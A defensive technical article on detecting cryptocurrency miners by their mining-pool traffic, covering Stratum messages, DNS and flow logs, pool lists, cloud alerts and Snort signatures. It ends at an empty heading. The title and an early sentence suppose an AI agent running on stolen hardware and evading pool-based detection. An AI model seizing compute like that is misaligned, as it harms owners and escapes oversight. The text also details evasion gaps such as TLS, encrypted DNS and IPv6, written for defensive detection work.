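# Detecting and blocking cryptocurrency miners by their mining-pool traffic, and how an AI agent's traffic differs

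## How a miner communicates with a mining pool

Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computer, such as a server or laptop, to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The attacker installs a mining program and receives the coins, while the owner pays for the electricity. *CJ-Sniffer* (Feng, Li and Sisodia, 2022) cites a report by the security group Unit 42 in which 17% of organisations with cloud infrastructure showed signs of cryptojacking between December 2020 and February 2021. *How to Detect Cryptocurrency Miners?* (Veselý and Žádník, 2019) points out that mining nobody in the organisation started usually means somebody has broken in. For whoever runs the network, the break-in may be a bigger worry than the wasted power.

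A mining program can hide fairly well on a computer, but its network connection is harder to hide. Nearly all mining programs depend on a mining pool, a server that hands out mining work to many computers and divides the reward among them. Defenders look for the connection to the pool and block it. An AI agent running on stolen hardware would not need a pool, so defenders would have to look for different traffic.

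### Proof of work, hash rate and difficulty

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin or Monero records its transactions in a blockchain, a public ledger that grows one block of transactions at a time. Computers compete to add the next block, and the winner receives new coins. In this contest, called proof of work, a miner takes the data of the proposed block, inserts a number called the nonce, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the output is small enough, the block is valid; otherwise, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) describes the classic version, in which the output must begin with a set number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work.

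Hash rate is the number of such attempts per second (H/s). Difficulty is the average number of attempts needed to find a valid block. Monero's technical specifications set a block interval of two minutes. The network recalculates the difficulty after every block, using the previous 720 blocks (about a day's worth), to keep the interval steady as machines join or leave.

Dividing the difficulty by the block interval gives an estimate of the miners' combined hash rate. CoinWarz's *Monero Hashrate Chart* listed a difficulty of 782 billion in May 2026. Dividing that by Monero's 120-second block interval gives 6.52 billion hashes per second (6.52 GH/s).

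### Why cryptojackers mostly mine Monero

Specialised chips called ASICs compute Bitcoin's hashes so much faster than ordinary processors that a hijacked laptop would earn practically nothing. Monero's developers wanted to prevent this, so since 30 November 2019 the currency has used a hash function called RandomX, which makes the miner run small, randomly generated programs full of arithmetic and branches, using a little over 2 GiB of memory. Ordinary processors are built for this kind of work, so specialised chips have less of an advantage.

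Feng and colleagues report that Monero dominates cryptojacking because it suits ordinary machines. They name the wrong hash function (CryptoNight, which RandomX had replaced three years before their paper), but RandomX also suits ordinary machines. Monero also conceals the sender, recipient and amount of each payment, which makes it attractive to thieves.

RandomX does not fully protect against specialised machines. According to CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*, one such machine, the Antminer X5, appeared in 2023, its maker announced a successor in January 2026, and Monero's developers responded with a second version of the algorithm. These machines reduce a stolen processor's share of the rewards, but they don't eliminate it as specialised machines did with Bitcoin. The memory requirement has more effect on which devices are worth stealing, and it makes cameras and routers poor targets.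 The project page of *RandomX* gives 1,700 H/s for a laptop processor and 20 H/s for a Raspberry Pi 3, a tiny hobby computer that has to use a slow low-memory mode.

### The wait for a miner working alone

Suppose the hidden miner skipped the pool and tried to find blocks by itself. If a block takes *D* attempts on average and the machine makes *h* attempts per second, the expected wait is *D/h* seconds. The difficulty *D* equals the block interval times the network's hash rate, so:

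expected wait for a block = block interval × network hash rate ÷ own hash rate

EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) puts the network's rate at 7.17 GH/s on 26 October 2026. A machine with one millionth of that rate, 7,170 H/s, would wait two million minutes, or about 3.8 years. The table applies the formula to real processors. The first three rates come from the RandomX project's 2019 measurements, and the last comes from *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X CPU*, a page by the pool operator Kryptex.

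| Processor | Hash rate | Expected wait for one block |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 | 20 H/s | about 1,360 years |
| Intel Core i7-8550U (laptop) | 1,700 H/s | about 16 years |
| Intel Core i9-9900K (desktop) | 5,770 H/s | about 4.7 years |
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X (high-end desktop) | 27,000 H/s | about 1 year |

Estimates of the network's hashrate vary considerably. Kryptex's *XMR mining pool* put it at 4.91 GH/s in July 2026, which would cut the laptop's wait to 11 years, still far longer than an attacker can expect to keep a stolen laptop.

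These are average waits, and actual waits vary widely. Earlier failures don't make the next attempt more likely to succeed, so a machine with an expected wait of 3.8 years has a 37% chance of finding nothing in that time.

A pool makes a miner's income more regular but does not raise the average. At 0.6 XMR (Monero's unit of currency) per block and 720 blocks a day, a miner with one millionth of the network's computing power earns 0.000432 XMR a day before the pool's fee, or about 17 US cents at the May 2026 price. Sums this small only add up across many machines, which is why attackers target so many.

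Even an attacker with many machines needs a server to hand out the work. A thousand of the laptops in the table, working together, would find a block about every six days, which is tolerable, but each would still need fresh data about the latest block. A Monero node, the program that keeps a copy of the blockchain, takes up about 100 GiB even in its reduced form, and few attackers would want to put that on every victim's disk. The server can be a public pool, which publishes its addresses and accepts anyone, or an unlisted pool that the attacker controls, and the miners have to connect to it in either case.

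### Shares

To pay its members fairly, a pool has to measure how much work each of them does. Each miner could take years to find a block, so the pool sets every miner a much easier target than the network's. A hash that meets the easier target is called a share, a partial solution that the miner sends to the pool as proof of the work it has done. When a share also meets the network's target, the pool has a block and divides the reward according to the shares each member has sent.

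A pool member can't take the reward for a winning block, because the pool writes its own wallet address into the block data before sending it out, and changing the address would change the hash.

Pools usually adjust the target so that each miner, fast or slow, finds a share about every 30 seconds, according to the explainer *How pools dispatch work and miners send shares back*.

### A Monero session, message by message

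Stratum is the message protocol that most miners and pools use to exchange jobs and shares. In its Monero variant each message is a single line of JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields, sent over TCP, the internet's standard two-way connection. The documentation for the proxy program of XMRig, a common Monero miner, gives a sample of each message under the title *Stratum mining protocol*. Shortened, and with simple labels in place of the long identifiers, a session starts with the miner's login:

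```
{"method": "login", "params": {"login": "48edfH…", "pass": "x", "agent": "XMRig/2.6.0"}}
```

The `login` field normally contains the wallet address to be paid, sometimes with a suffix naming the individual machine. The `agent` field identifies the mining program. Veselý and Žádník found that pools seldom use the password and that most programs send "x". Newer miners add an `algo` field listing the hash functions they support, such as `rx/0` for RandomX.

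The pool's reply contains the first job:

```
{"result": {"id": "SESSION-1", "job": {"blob": "070780…", "job_id": "JOB-1", "target": "b88d0600"}, "status": "OK"}}
```

The `blob` is the block data to be hashed, about 76 bytes long. The miner may change only four of those bytes, the nonce. The `target` sets the difficulty of a share. Its bytes are in reverse order, so `b88d0600` stands for the hexadecimal number 00068db8, or 429,496. The corresponding four bytes of the hash can take about 4.29 billion values, so one attempt in 10,000 falls below the target. Finding a block took about 860 billion attempts in October 2026, so roughly one such share in 86 million would also be a block. Current jobs usually include the block's `height` (its position in the chain) and a `seed_hash`, from which the miner builds the large table that RandomX keeps in memory.

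The laptop from the table would find a share at this target every six seconds or so. The pool would then raise the difficulty, simply by putting a lower target in the next job. On finding a share, the miner submits it:

```
{"method": "submit", "params": {"id": "SESSION-1", "job_id": "JOB-1", "nonce": "d0030040", "result": "e1364b…cdb40100"}}
```

The `nonce` is the number that worked and `result` is the hash it produced. Reversing the last four bytes of the hash gives 111,821, which is below 429,496, so the share is good. The pool checks that the job is still current and that nobody has already submitted the same nonce for it, and normally repeats the hash calculation itself. Then it confirms:

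```
{"result": {"status": "OK"}, "error": null}
```

A bad share brings an error message instead, for example "Low difficulty share". The miner meanwhile keeps working on the same job until the pool sends another:

```
{"method": "job", "params": {"blob": "0707d5…", "job_id": "JOB-2", "target": "b88d0600"}}
```

The pool sends this message unprompted, typically because someone in the network has found a block. The old job is now useless, and the miner has to drop it. The cycle of submissions, confirmations and new jobs then repeats until the session ends, which can take days on one connection. Many miners also send a short `keepalived` message after about a minute with nothing to submit, to stop the pool from closing the connection.

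How often the pool sends jobs depends on the blockchain, because a miner almost never runs out of nonces before its job expires. The laptop would need 29 days to try all 4.29 billion nonces, and a job expires after about two minutes. How often the miner sends shares depends on its own speed. Feng and colleagues found that outgoing packets increased in proportion to hash rate, but that can only hold while the difficulty stays fixed. If a pool adjusts the difficulty to aim for one share every 30 seconds, slow and fast machines send shares at about the same rate.

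A miner needs little bandwidth to communicate with a pool. Feng and colleagues report that a job is at least 285 bytes and a submitted result is usually over 200. A miner that receives a job every two minutes and submits a result every 30 seconds would exchange about one megabyte a day with the pool, less than many web pages.

### How the Bitcoin and Ethereum variants open

Stratum has no binding standard. Pool operators introduced the Bitcoin variant in late 2012 to replace an older protocol, and Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol* notes that it has since developed only by discussion and implementation. Other currencies adapted it as they liked. (A redesigned successor, Stratum V2, also exists.) Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Under the Dark*, compared documentation, earlier research and the traffic of real mining programs, and settled on three variants as the most common. The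 opening message is enough to tell them apart:

| Variant | Method in the first message | What the miner sends with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | `mining.subscribe` | often nothing; a username follows in `mining.authorize` |
| Ethereum | `eth_submitLogin` | a wallet address |
| Monero | `login` | a wallet address, a password and usually the program's name |

Pools sometimes use a variant for currencies other than the one it is named after. Litecoin and Zcash pools also use the Bitcoin variant, and most Ethereum pools accepted both of the first two variants. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, but related currencies such as Ethereum Classic did not. The Monero variant matters most for detecting cryptojacking because Monero miners and pools use no other.

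### What an observer on the network can see

The natural place to watch for mining traffic is the gateway, where an organisation's network joins the internet. One sensor there covers every machine that connects to an outside pool, including machines where security software can't be installed. It misses traffic between machines inside the network. If the gateway gives all internal machines one shared address, a sensor on its outer side can detect that a machine is mining but can't identify which one.

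Observers at the gateway work with three main kinds of record.

| Record | What it shows about a mining session | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DNS log | which machine looked up the pool's domain name, and when | everything after the lookup; any pool that the miner reaches by numeric address |
| Flow record | both addresses and ports, start and end times, packet and byte counts | the messages themselves |
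| Packet capture | every packet, including the wallet address and the jobs | the text of encrypted messages |

Before a program can connect to a name such as pool.example.com, it requests the name's numeric address from a domain name system (DNS) server. An organisation that runs its own DNS server can log the request.

A flow record summarizes one connection without its contents. Flow records take few enough resources to keep for a whole network, whereas Veselý and Žádník consider full packet capture too resource-intensive for long-term monitoring. On big networks, flow records may cover only a sample of packets. The internet provider that supplied Zhang and colleagues with data examined one packet in a thousand. A miner that submits a share every 30 seconds exchanges some 6,500 messages with its pool in a day, so that sample would include about six or seven of them, plus a few acknowledgements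 that carry no data.

TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, removes most of the advantage of packet capture because it hides the contents of the messages, including the word "login" and the wallet address. The IP addresses, packet sizes and timing remain visible. Many pools offer Stratum over TLS, and an attacker can switch it on with almost no effort.

Port numbers, which identify the service a connection is for, are of limited use in detecting miners because mining has no port of its own. Pools often use 80 or 443, the ports for web traffic, because firewalls allow connections on them.

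### Three measures of accuracy

Any method that sorts connections into mining and harmless makes two kinds of mistake, and three measures describe them:

- False-positive rate: the share of harmless connections that the detector wrongly flags.
- Precision: the share of flagged connections that really are mining.
- Recall: the share of mining connections that the detector flags.

A detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have very low precision, because mining is rare. Suppose a network has a million connections a day, ten of them mining, and a detector finds all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless connections. Its recall is perfect and its false-positive rate is 0.1%, but about 1,000 of its 1,010 daily alerts are false, so its precision is only 1%. A published false-positive rate therefore means little unless one knows how much harmless traffic the detector will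 face.

### Why the miner has to keep connecting

An attacker can change the connection's domain name, port, encryption and server, but can't easily avoid contacting a server repeatedly for as long as the miner earns money. Shares earn nothing until they reach the pool, and they lose their value when the next block appears. A miner that fetched a job only once an hour to avoid detection would lose about 97% of its earnings, because the job would stay valid for two minutes on average and the other 58 minutes of hashing would be wasted.

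## Checking DNS lookups and connections against lists of known pools

Defenders can collect the server names and ports that public pools publish, then check whether any machine on their network looks up those names or connects to those servers. This is the easiest way to find a miner because it requires only a DNS log, a connection log and the list of pools. Most of the work is keeping the list current.

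### Keeping the two logs

One log comes from the organisation's resolver, the DNS server that looks up names for its machines. *Resolver query logging* (Amazon Web Services, 2025) describes such a log in Amazon's cloud, which records the name requested, the time, the address and identifier of the machine that made the request, and the IP address in the answer. The answers are worth keeping because they show which name a machine had looked up before it connected to a given address.

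A DNS resolver caches each answer for a while, and AWS doesn't log lookups that it answers from the cache. A miner that reconnects several times in a few minutes may therefore leave only one log entry.

The other log holds flow records of outbound connections, which show whether a machine that looked up a pool then connected to it. These records also cover miners that never use the organisation's resolver.

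### Matching, and tracing a hit to a machine

Matching lookups against a list of pools is a plain text search. A typical rule, *Monero Crypto Coin Mining Pool Lookup* (Roth, 2021), is written in Sigma, a common format for log searches. It lists 20 names, such as `pool.supportxmr.com`, and raises a high-severity alert when a lookup contains any of them. One entry, `xmrpool.eu`, is a pool's entire domain, so visiting the pool's website sets off the same alert as mining.

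RuleHound's *DNS Events Related To Mining Pools* describes a stricter rule, which ignores lookups that the resolver rejected or answered with a local address such as 127.0.0.1. This reduces false alarms, but DNS filters often block pools by responding in the same way. On a network with such a filter, the rule would miss infected machines whose miners the filter had stopped, even though those machines still need cleaning.

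A hit in the DNS log normally includes the machine's internal address, but a flow record from outside the gateway may show only the shared address and a port number. The gateway gives each connection its own port and can log which machine is using it. For example, if a sensor records a connection to a pool from 203.0.113.7, port 41822, the gateway's log might show that the port belonged to the internal address 10.2.8.44 at the time. The log of address assignments might then show that 10.2.8.44 was a laptop in the accounts department.

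The clocks used to timestamp these logs have to be synchronized, because the gateway soon reuses the port for another connection. The logs also have to go back to when the connection started, possibly days earlier, because the gateway may have logged the port only at that point.

### How defenders build the lists

Veselý and Žádník of Brno University of Technology describe two methods of finding miners, one of which is a public catalogue of pools called sMaSheD. They identified the largest pools for each currency from the hash rates that pools announce and the signatures that most pools leave in the blocks they find. They then copied the server names and ports from the pools' web pages by hand. In August 2018, the catalogue covered 58 pools, with 212 server names and 987 IP addresses.

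The names change slowly, but the addresses need constant checking. A large pool may have many servers behind one name and direct miners to different ones depending on where they are. Pools that rent cloud servers also give up addresses, which the cloud provider then assigns to other customers. Veselý and Žádník therefore have the catalogue look up every name again at intervals and send each server an opening mining message. It records one of three results:

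- UP: the server replied with a valid mining message.
- LISTEN: the server accepted the connection but gave an empty response, perhaps because it runs some other service.
- DOWN: no connection was possible.

A full round of 3,954 checks took about an hour. The catalogue keeps old results, so an analyst investigating a flow record from March, for example, can look up whether the address belonged to a working pool at the time.

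The catalogue can't include pools that don't advertise. Veselý and Žádník give the example of Bitfury, a company whose private pool had about 3% of Bitcoin's hash rate, but they are reassured that private pools make up a small part of the total. This is less reassuring for cryptojacking, because attackers have more reason than ordinary miners to avoid public pools. Veselý and Žádník also tried to find unlisted servers by generating likely names from currency abbreviations, country codes and pool domains, but nearly all the names they tried didn't exist.

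Malware samples can fill some of the gaps, because a mining program has to contain its server's address or some way of finding it. For example, *CryptoCatch* (2026) extracted three proxy addresses from scripts that mine inside a web browser. This only works once somebody has found the malware. Researchers can also scan the internet for servers that respond to Stratum messages, which can find pools that have no website and appear in no known sample.

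Most organisations get their lists from a threat feed, a regularly updated collection of harmful domain names and IP addresses maintained by a company or volunteers. For example, one query on KQL Search, a site for sharing log searches, downloads a list of cryptocurrency domains from a public code repository every time it runs. An organisation using the query gets updates automatically, including any mistakes the maintainers make.

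A new list needs a trial before anyone uses it to block traffic. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) shows how to do this on a large scale. Researchers captured a week of DNS answers on a research and education network, over 890 million packets, and worked out which answers several free blocklists would have blocked. A smaller organisation can run a new list against last week's DNS log and review the matches.

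### Finding pools that are not on a list

Veselý and Žádník's other method starts from flow records and adds to the list as it runs. Their program groups the records by source address, destination address and destination port, then calculates figures such as average packet size, packets per minute and duration for each group. Mining connections tend to have small packets and last for hours, and few end in an abrupt reset. In the researchers' data, more than half of the mining groups had an average packet size between 105 and 110 bytes, compared with less than a tenth of the others.

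A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that software derives from labelled examples, uses these figures to pick out suspicious groups. The program then connects to the server in question as if it were a miner and requests a job. If the server responds like a pool, the program adds it to the list. It also records the servers that turn out to be harmless, so it doesn't test them again.

The researchers tested this on traffic from three large organisations on the Czech research and education network, with more than 50,000 users between them. Fifteen minutes of traffic in February 2018 contained 273 mining groups and 356,574 others. The decision tree found 95.3% of the mining groups and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the rest. It therefore raised about 9,300 false alarms and 260 correct ones, a precision of under 3%, so without the second step the method would be useless to a human analyst.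 The researchers' simpler, hand-written rules found 89.7% of the mining groups and would have needed over three times as many test connections.

Veselý and Žádník report no errors for the complete method, but they acknowledge that the same method produced the labels, so the result doesn't really test its accuracy. If the tree missed a miner whose pool wasn't on the list, the miner was labeled as harmless traffic and the miss was counted as a correct result.

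### Alerts from the cloud providers

Cloud providers run their customers' DNS resolvers and networks, so they can check lookups and connections against pool lists themselves. The three largest all sell this as part of a broader security service.

| Service | Alert for a lookup | Alert for a connection | Default severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS GuardDuty | `CryptoCurrency:EC2/BitcoinTool.B!DNS` | `CryptoCurrency:EC2/BitcoinTool.B` | High |
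| Google Security Command Center | `Malware: Cryptomining Bad Domain` | `Malware: Cryptomining Bad IP` | Low |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | `Digital currency mining activity` | not among its DNS alerts | Low |

GuardDuty needs the least preparation. According to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*, it starts reading DNS and flow logs as soon as the customer switches it on, even if the customer keeps no such logs. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* explains that its alerts cover Bitcoin "or other cryptocurrency-related activity", so a server that only manages a wallet can trigger them. For such a server, AWS recommends a suppression rule that hides that type of alert for that machine. The rule would also hide the alert if an attacker later installed a miner there.

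GuardDuty also raises a high-severity alert for some cryptocurrency domains with a poor reputation. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces machine learning domain reputation model to expand threat detection* describes a model that scores domains by their popularity, history and links to known malicious or cryptocurrency-related domains and addresses. GuardDuty may therefore detect a pool before anyone has listed it.

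Customers can use a list based on GuardDuty's data in the DNS firewall, but the list leaves out domains that came from third parties, according to AWS's *Amazon Route 53 now integrates with Amazon GuardDuty threat intelligence* (2023). So a customer could receive an alert about a pool while the firewall, using that list, let the lookup through.

Google's alerts take a little more setup. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* tells customers to switch on DNS logging, because without it the service has no lookups to check. For connections, Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* lists flow logs, firewall logs and the logs of Google's address translation service as sources. Google Cloud's *Malware: Cryptomining Bad IP* shows that the alert names the virtual machine and its project, so the customer doesn't have to trace the address by hand.

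The low severity is odd, because Google treats these alerts in its best practices as evidence that a mining program is already running and urges customers to investigate immediately. A security team that works through its alerts in order of severity would reach these alerts last. Teams that don't expect mining on their machines should probably raise the priority.

Microsoft bases its alert on DNS lookups and cautions that the activity may be legitimate. According to Microsoft's *Alerts for DNS*, the alerts cover only machines that use the default resolvers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Since August 2023, new customers have received the DNS alerts only with Defender for Servers Plan 2, so a lack of alerts may mean only that an organisation's plan doesn't include them.

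### What a pool lookup proves

Cisco, which runs a DNS filtering service called Umbrella, has counted the customers with mining lookups in their traffic. TechTarget's *Cisco found cryptomining activity within 69% of customers* (2021) reports the count, which covers January to December 2020. No comparable count of organisations seems to have appeared since, and mining has changed too much for the 69% to serve as a current estimate.

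A single machine can put a large organisation in the count, so even for 2020 the figure doesn't mean that attackers were mining at two-thirds of Cisco's customers. If one device in a thousand looked up a mining domain at some point in the year, an organisation with 1,200 devices would have about a 70% chance of being included. Unit 42's lower figure of 17% covered only cloud users and a much shorter period.

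Technology companies had more mining traffic than any other industry. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco's researchers suspected some of the lookups came from employees there who were trying to install miners on their work computers, perhaps without knowing that company policy forbade it.

More recent figures tend to count traffic instead of organisations. Akamai, which delivers a large share of the world's web traffic, looked for connections to public pools and found higher education among the most affected sectors. Akamai's *Cryptominers’ Anatomy* suggests that universities attract attackers because they have a lot of computing power and often leave it unattended. But users also run miners themselves. Veselý and Žádník cite news reports of students mining dogecoin on university computers at Harvard and Imperial College London, and of a Czech member of parliament who mined cryptocurrency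 in subsidised accommodation. Flow records can't show whether a user is mining willingly or an attacker has hijacked the computer, since the software and the pools are the same in both cases.

Counts of blocked lookups are even harder to interpret. Quad9, a public resolver that refuses to look up harmful names, blocked more than 146 million lookups of a single fraudulent domain, unrelated to mining, in the first half of 2026. Nobody could work out from that count how many machines were affected. Blocking a miner may even increase the number of lookups. A miner that reaches its pool can make one lookup and stay connected for days, while a blocked miner that tries again every five seconds makes 17,280 lookups a day.

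A DNS lookup alone doesn't show that a machine contacted the pool, because security software and analysts also look up suspicious names to check them. If flow records show that the machine connected to the address in the DNS answer within a few seconds and stayed connected for hours, it was probably mining. If they show no connection, the next step is to find out which program made the lookup.

The monitoring company Datadog used to have a rule that identified a program as a miner if it had looked up a mining pool, though the company advised customers to confirm this by checking for increased processor use. Datadog retired the rule on 15 May 2026 and replaced it with one that combines several signs of mining, according to its *DNS lookup for cryptocurrency mining pool*.

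### Stale entries

Lists go out of date quickly. Six of the 20 names in Roth's rule belong to MineXMR, which was Monero's largest pool when it announced that it would close on 12 August 2022. The closure date was less than ten months after the date of the rule. ForkLog's *Monero’s largest mining pool MineXMR to shut down* put its share of the network's hash rate at about 40%, and *MINEXMR, Monero’s Largest Mining Pool, To Shut Down On August 12th* (2022) put it at up to 48%. Its miners had to go somewhere else. The rule doesn't include Kryptex, which was running a Monero pool in July 2026.

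An outdated name on the list does little harm. If old malware still looks up MineXMR, the DNS log shows repeated lookups, usually answered with an error or an unrelated address, and the flow records show no lasting connection. The machine earns the attacker nothing but is still infected. Missing names are a bigger problem because lookups of those pools trigger no alert. A simple precaution is to check the list every month or so against the current server names of the largest Monero pools.

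List updates can't keep up with servers that exist only briefly. Infoblox's *Cybercrime Has Become an Industrialized Economy* found that 44% of threat-related domains were active for one day between June 2025 and June 2026, and that 88% appeared in no more than one customer's environment. These figures cover all kinds of threats, not only mining. Public pools last much longer because their operators need to attract miners, but an attacker's own unlisted pool can be gone before anyone reports it.

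### Addresses shared with harmless sites

An outdated IP address on the list is worse than an outdated domain name, because someone else may now be using the address. A pool's former cloud server could now host an online shop, and every customer would look like a miner. The same thing happens when a pool and a harmless website share an address, as they can behind some hosting services.

This kind of false alarm is fairly easy to recognise if the organisation keeps both DNS and connection logs. Many unrelated machines suddenly connect to the listed address, mostly for a short time, and the DNS log shows that they looked up the shop's name, not the pool's. Listing the port along with the address prevents some of these false alarms, but not if the pool and the shop both use port 443. Domain names are safer to block than addresses, because blocking the shared address would also cut off the shop.

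### Connections without a lookup

Malware can also contain the pool's numeric address and so need no lookup. The DNS log then has no entry for the pool, and the flow records show a connection to an address that no recent DNS answer contained. If the address is on the list, the defender still gets an alert. However, GuardDuty's alerts based on flow logs don't support IPv6, the newer and longer form of internet address, so a miner that connects directly to an IPv6 address avoids both the lookup alert and the connection alert.

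Defenders can search for connections that had no DNS lookup, whether or not the address is on a list. Many results will be harmless, because some ordinary programs have built-in addresses and others reuse a DNS answer from hours earlier. Limiting the search to connections that lasted several hours and carried little data leaves fewer results to review.

### Encrypted DNS

A miner that does need a lookup can keep it out of the organisation's DNS log by sending it to any public resolver outside the organisation. If the lookup is encrypted, a sensor at the gateway cannot read it either. The two common forms of encrypted lookup are DNS over TLS, which normally uses its own port (853), and DNS over HTTPS, which uses port 443 and looks much like web browsing. With either form, flow records still show a connection to the outside resolver, followed by one to the pool.

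GuardDuty can't read a machine's lookups if the machine uses another company's resolver or one that the customer has set up, and Microsoft's alerts have the same limitation. AWS partly compensates with three medium-severity alerts, which cover unusual use of a public resolver, DNS over HTTPS and DNS over TLS. These alerts depend on the machine having no recent history of contacting that resolver. Such an alert is worth investigating on a server that normally uses only the AWS resolver, but a miner's lookups would not stand out on a machine whose legitimate software already uses the same outside resolver.

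Encrypted DNS hides the pool's name but not the connection to it. A defender can still find the miner in flow records if the list has the pool's current IP address.

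## Recognising the Stratum protocol in unencrypted traffic

If a miner doesn't encrypt its connection, a sensor at the gateway can detect it even when its pool isn't on any list. The sensor reads the messages and looks for a payload signature, which is a text or byte pattern inside packets. For Stratum, a few field names from the opening message are usually enough, because very little other traffic looks like the login that opens a Monero mining session.

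### How a signature matches a miner's login

Snort is a free program that compares network traffic with a set of rules. One of them, number 46237, dates from early 2018. According to Cisco Talos' *PUA-OTHER Cryptocurrency Miner outbound connection attempt*, it looks for an attempt to join a pool, in the form of a login with a user ID, a password and an agent (the name of the mining program). A simplified rule with the same conditions might read:

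```
alert tcp $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any (
  msg:"Possible Monero miner login";
  flow:to_server,established;
  content:"|22|method|22|"; content:"|22|login|22|";
  content:"|22|pass|22|"; content:"|22|agent|22|";
  sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

The first line restricts the rule to TCP traffic from the organisation's machines to the outside, and `any` matches any port at both ends. The `flow` condition requires an open connection and a message from the side that opened it, so a stray packet can't set off the rule. A web page containing a sample login can't set it off either, because that text travels in the other direction.

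Each `content` condition is a piece of text that the message must contain, and `|22|` is the code for a quotation mark. A login from XMRig contains all four pieces. The rule matches the names separately because programs space their JSON differently. A rule that matched `"method":"login"` as one string would miss a miner that puts a space after the colon.

The rule doesn't refer to a particular pool, address or port, so it works as well on a server that an attacker rented an hour ago as on a large public pool. The alert also includes the server's address, which the defender can add straight to the list. The defender can then search old flow records for other machines that connected to the same server before the rule was in place.

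### A case where the addresses kept changing

*Using Zeek, Snort, and Grafana to Detect Crypto Mining Malware* (Fitzmaurice, 2024) describes six months of attacks on a honeypot, a decoy computer left open to intruders. The attackers guessed its password and installed RedTail, malware that contains parts of XMRig. RedTail connected to a server on port 2137 and sent it Stratum messages in plain text.

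Snort's default configuration raised no alert. Rule 46237 was six years old by then, so the default configuration had probably omitted or disabled it. Fitzmaurice recognised the Stratum messages by opening the port 2137 connection in Wireshark, a program for reading captured packets. To detect such sessions automatically, Fitzmaurice then installed zeek-cryptomining, a free add-on for the network monitor Zeek, and Zeek began to log them.

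Between 12 September and 15 November 2024, the attackers broke in from three addresses and changed the version of RedTail for ordinary 64-bit processors five times. A defender relying on lists of known addresses and files would have missed those changes. Fitzmaurice's rules kept working and produced no false positives, though the lack of false positives is not strong evidence because one analyst's test network carries little other traffic.

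Some older evidence comes from larger networks. Ketelslegers, of Cisco's research group Talos, reports that rule 46237 and a second rule for XMRig were together the most frequently triggered Snort rules on Cisco Meraki equipment in 2018. This ranking, like a count of blocked lookups, doesn't show how many machines were mining.

### What an investigator can read in the messages

The username is usually the most useful field. Veselý and Žádník explain that some pools require members to register and use their account name as the username, while others accept a wallet address. Besides the machine's suffix, either kind of username may include an email address, to which the pool sends a warning if the miner stops. An email address or nickname can help identify a person, but a Monero address alone rarely does, because the blockchain conceals the payments.

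A wallet address is still useful for connecting incidents. If 40 servers log in with the same address, they are probably part of one attacker's campaign. Two addresses on the same server suggest two separate break-ins. Cisco Talos often finds several attackers' miners on one compromised computer, and removing only the miner that caused the alert would leave the others running.

The `agent` and `algo` fields help an investigator match a login to a program found on the machine. Some miners may still use GetWork or GetBlockTemplate, two alternatives to Stratum that zeek-cryptomining also detects. Extensions to these protocols can reveal the names, addresses and ports of a pool's other servers, which a defender can add to the list too.

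A login proves only that a program tried to join a pool. The pool's replies show whether it succeeded, and the accepted shares show how much work the machine did:

hash rate ≈ accepted shares × average attempts per share ÷ time

Suppose a laptop submits 120 accepted shares in an hour, at a target that takes 51,000 attempts on average to meet. Its hash rate is about 1,700 H/s. At the network hash rate of October 2026, that earns roughly 0.0001 XMR a day, or four US cents at the May price. An investigator who knows how long each machine was mining can add up their earnings to estimate what the attacker made from the break-in. The total will often be much less than the owner spent on electricity and repairs.

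### Measuring earnings from the traffic

Recabarren and Carbunar (2017), in *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol*, tested this kind of calculation against real payments. They were concerned about the safety of legitimate miners. In Venezuela, for example, intelligence police were hunting Bitcoin miners to extort money from them or seize their machines, and anyone who could read a miner's traffic could pick out the richest targets.

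They ran an AntMiner S7, a specialised Bitcoin machine, at 13 different speeds for 24 hours each and recorded its traffic with a pool called F2Pool. In Bitcoin's version of Stratum, the pool announces the difficulty of a share as a number, and each unit of difficulty stands for 2³² (about 4.3 billion) attempts. So:

hash rate = difficulty × 2³² ÷ average time per accepted share

At full speed the machine reported 4,721 billion hashes per second, and the formula gave 4,571 billion, about 3% less. Recabarren and Carbunar then used the pool's published rate to convert the hash rates into daily payments, and their estimates were off by between 1.75% and 6.5%.

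A miner's hash rate can also be estimated from only the times at which it sends packets, which an internet provider's logs might record. F2Pool started every session at a difficulty of 1,024 and kept it there until it had received at least 50 shares. Anyone who knew this could time the first 50 packets and calculate the hash rate without reading their contents. In one test, the machine sent 54 shares in 50.7 seconds, which implies 4,680 billion hashes per second, 16% above the rate it reported. The error in the estimated payments ranged from 0.53% to 34.4%.

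Both results come from one model of machine and one pool, and the second depends on that pool's fixed starting difficulty. But an observer can clearly learn a good deal about a miner from the timing of its traffic, which encryption doesn't hide.

### False alarms

Nobody seems to have published a false-positive rate for these rules on a large network. Cisco Talos lists "no known false positives" for rule 46237 but doesn't say how much traffic that covers. For a comparable signature, Juniper Networks' *HTTP* (2019) lists false positives as "unknown" but still recommends dropping the connection. It would be safer to run a new signature with alerts only for a week or two first.

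A rule that requires several specific fields should produce few false alarms, but a looser rule can easily match other traffic. For example, the Bitcoin wallet Electrum exchanges JSON messages with its servers using methods such as `blockchain.headers.subscribe`, and its protocol was also originally called Stratum. A rule that searched for `subscribe` would flag every Electrum user on the network, but searching for `mining.subscribe` would avoid this.

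Defenders can also trigger the rule themselves. Veselý and Žádník built a program that tests suspected servers by sending them an opening mining message. A sensor between that program and the internet can't distinguish the test from a real miner, so the rule needs an exception for the testing machine.

A signature can't distinguish willing miners from hijacked machines any better than flow records can. The username may help if it contains an employee's email address or usual nickname. Otherwise, somebody has to examine the computer.

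### Miners that a signature misses

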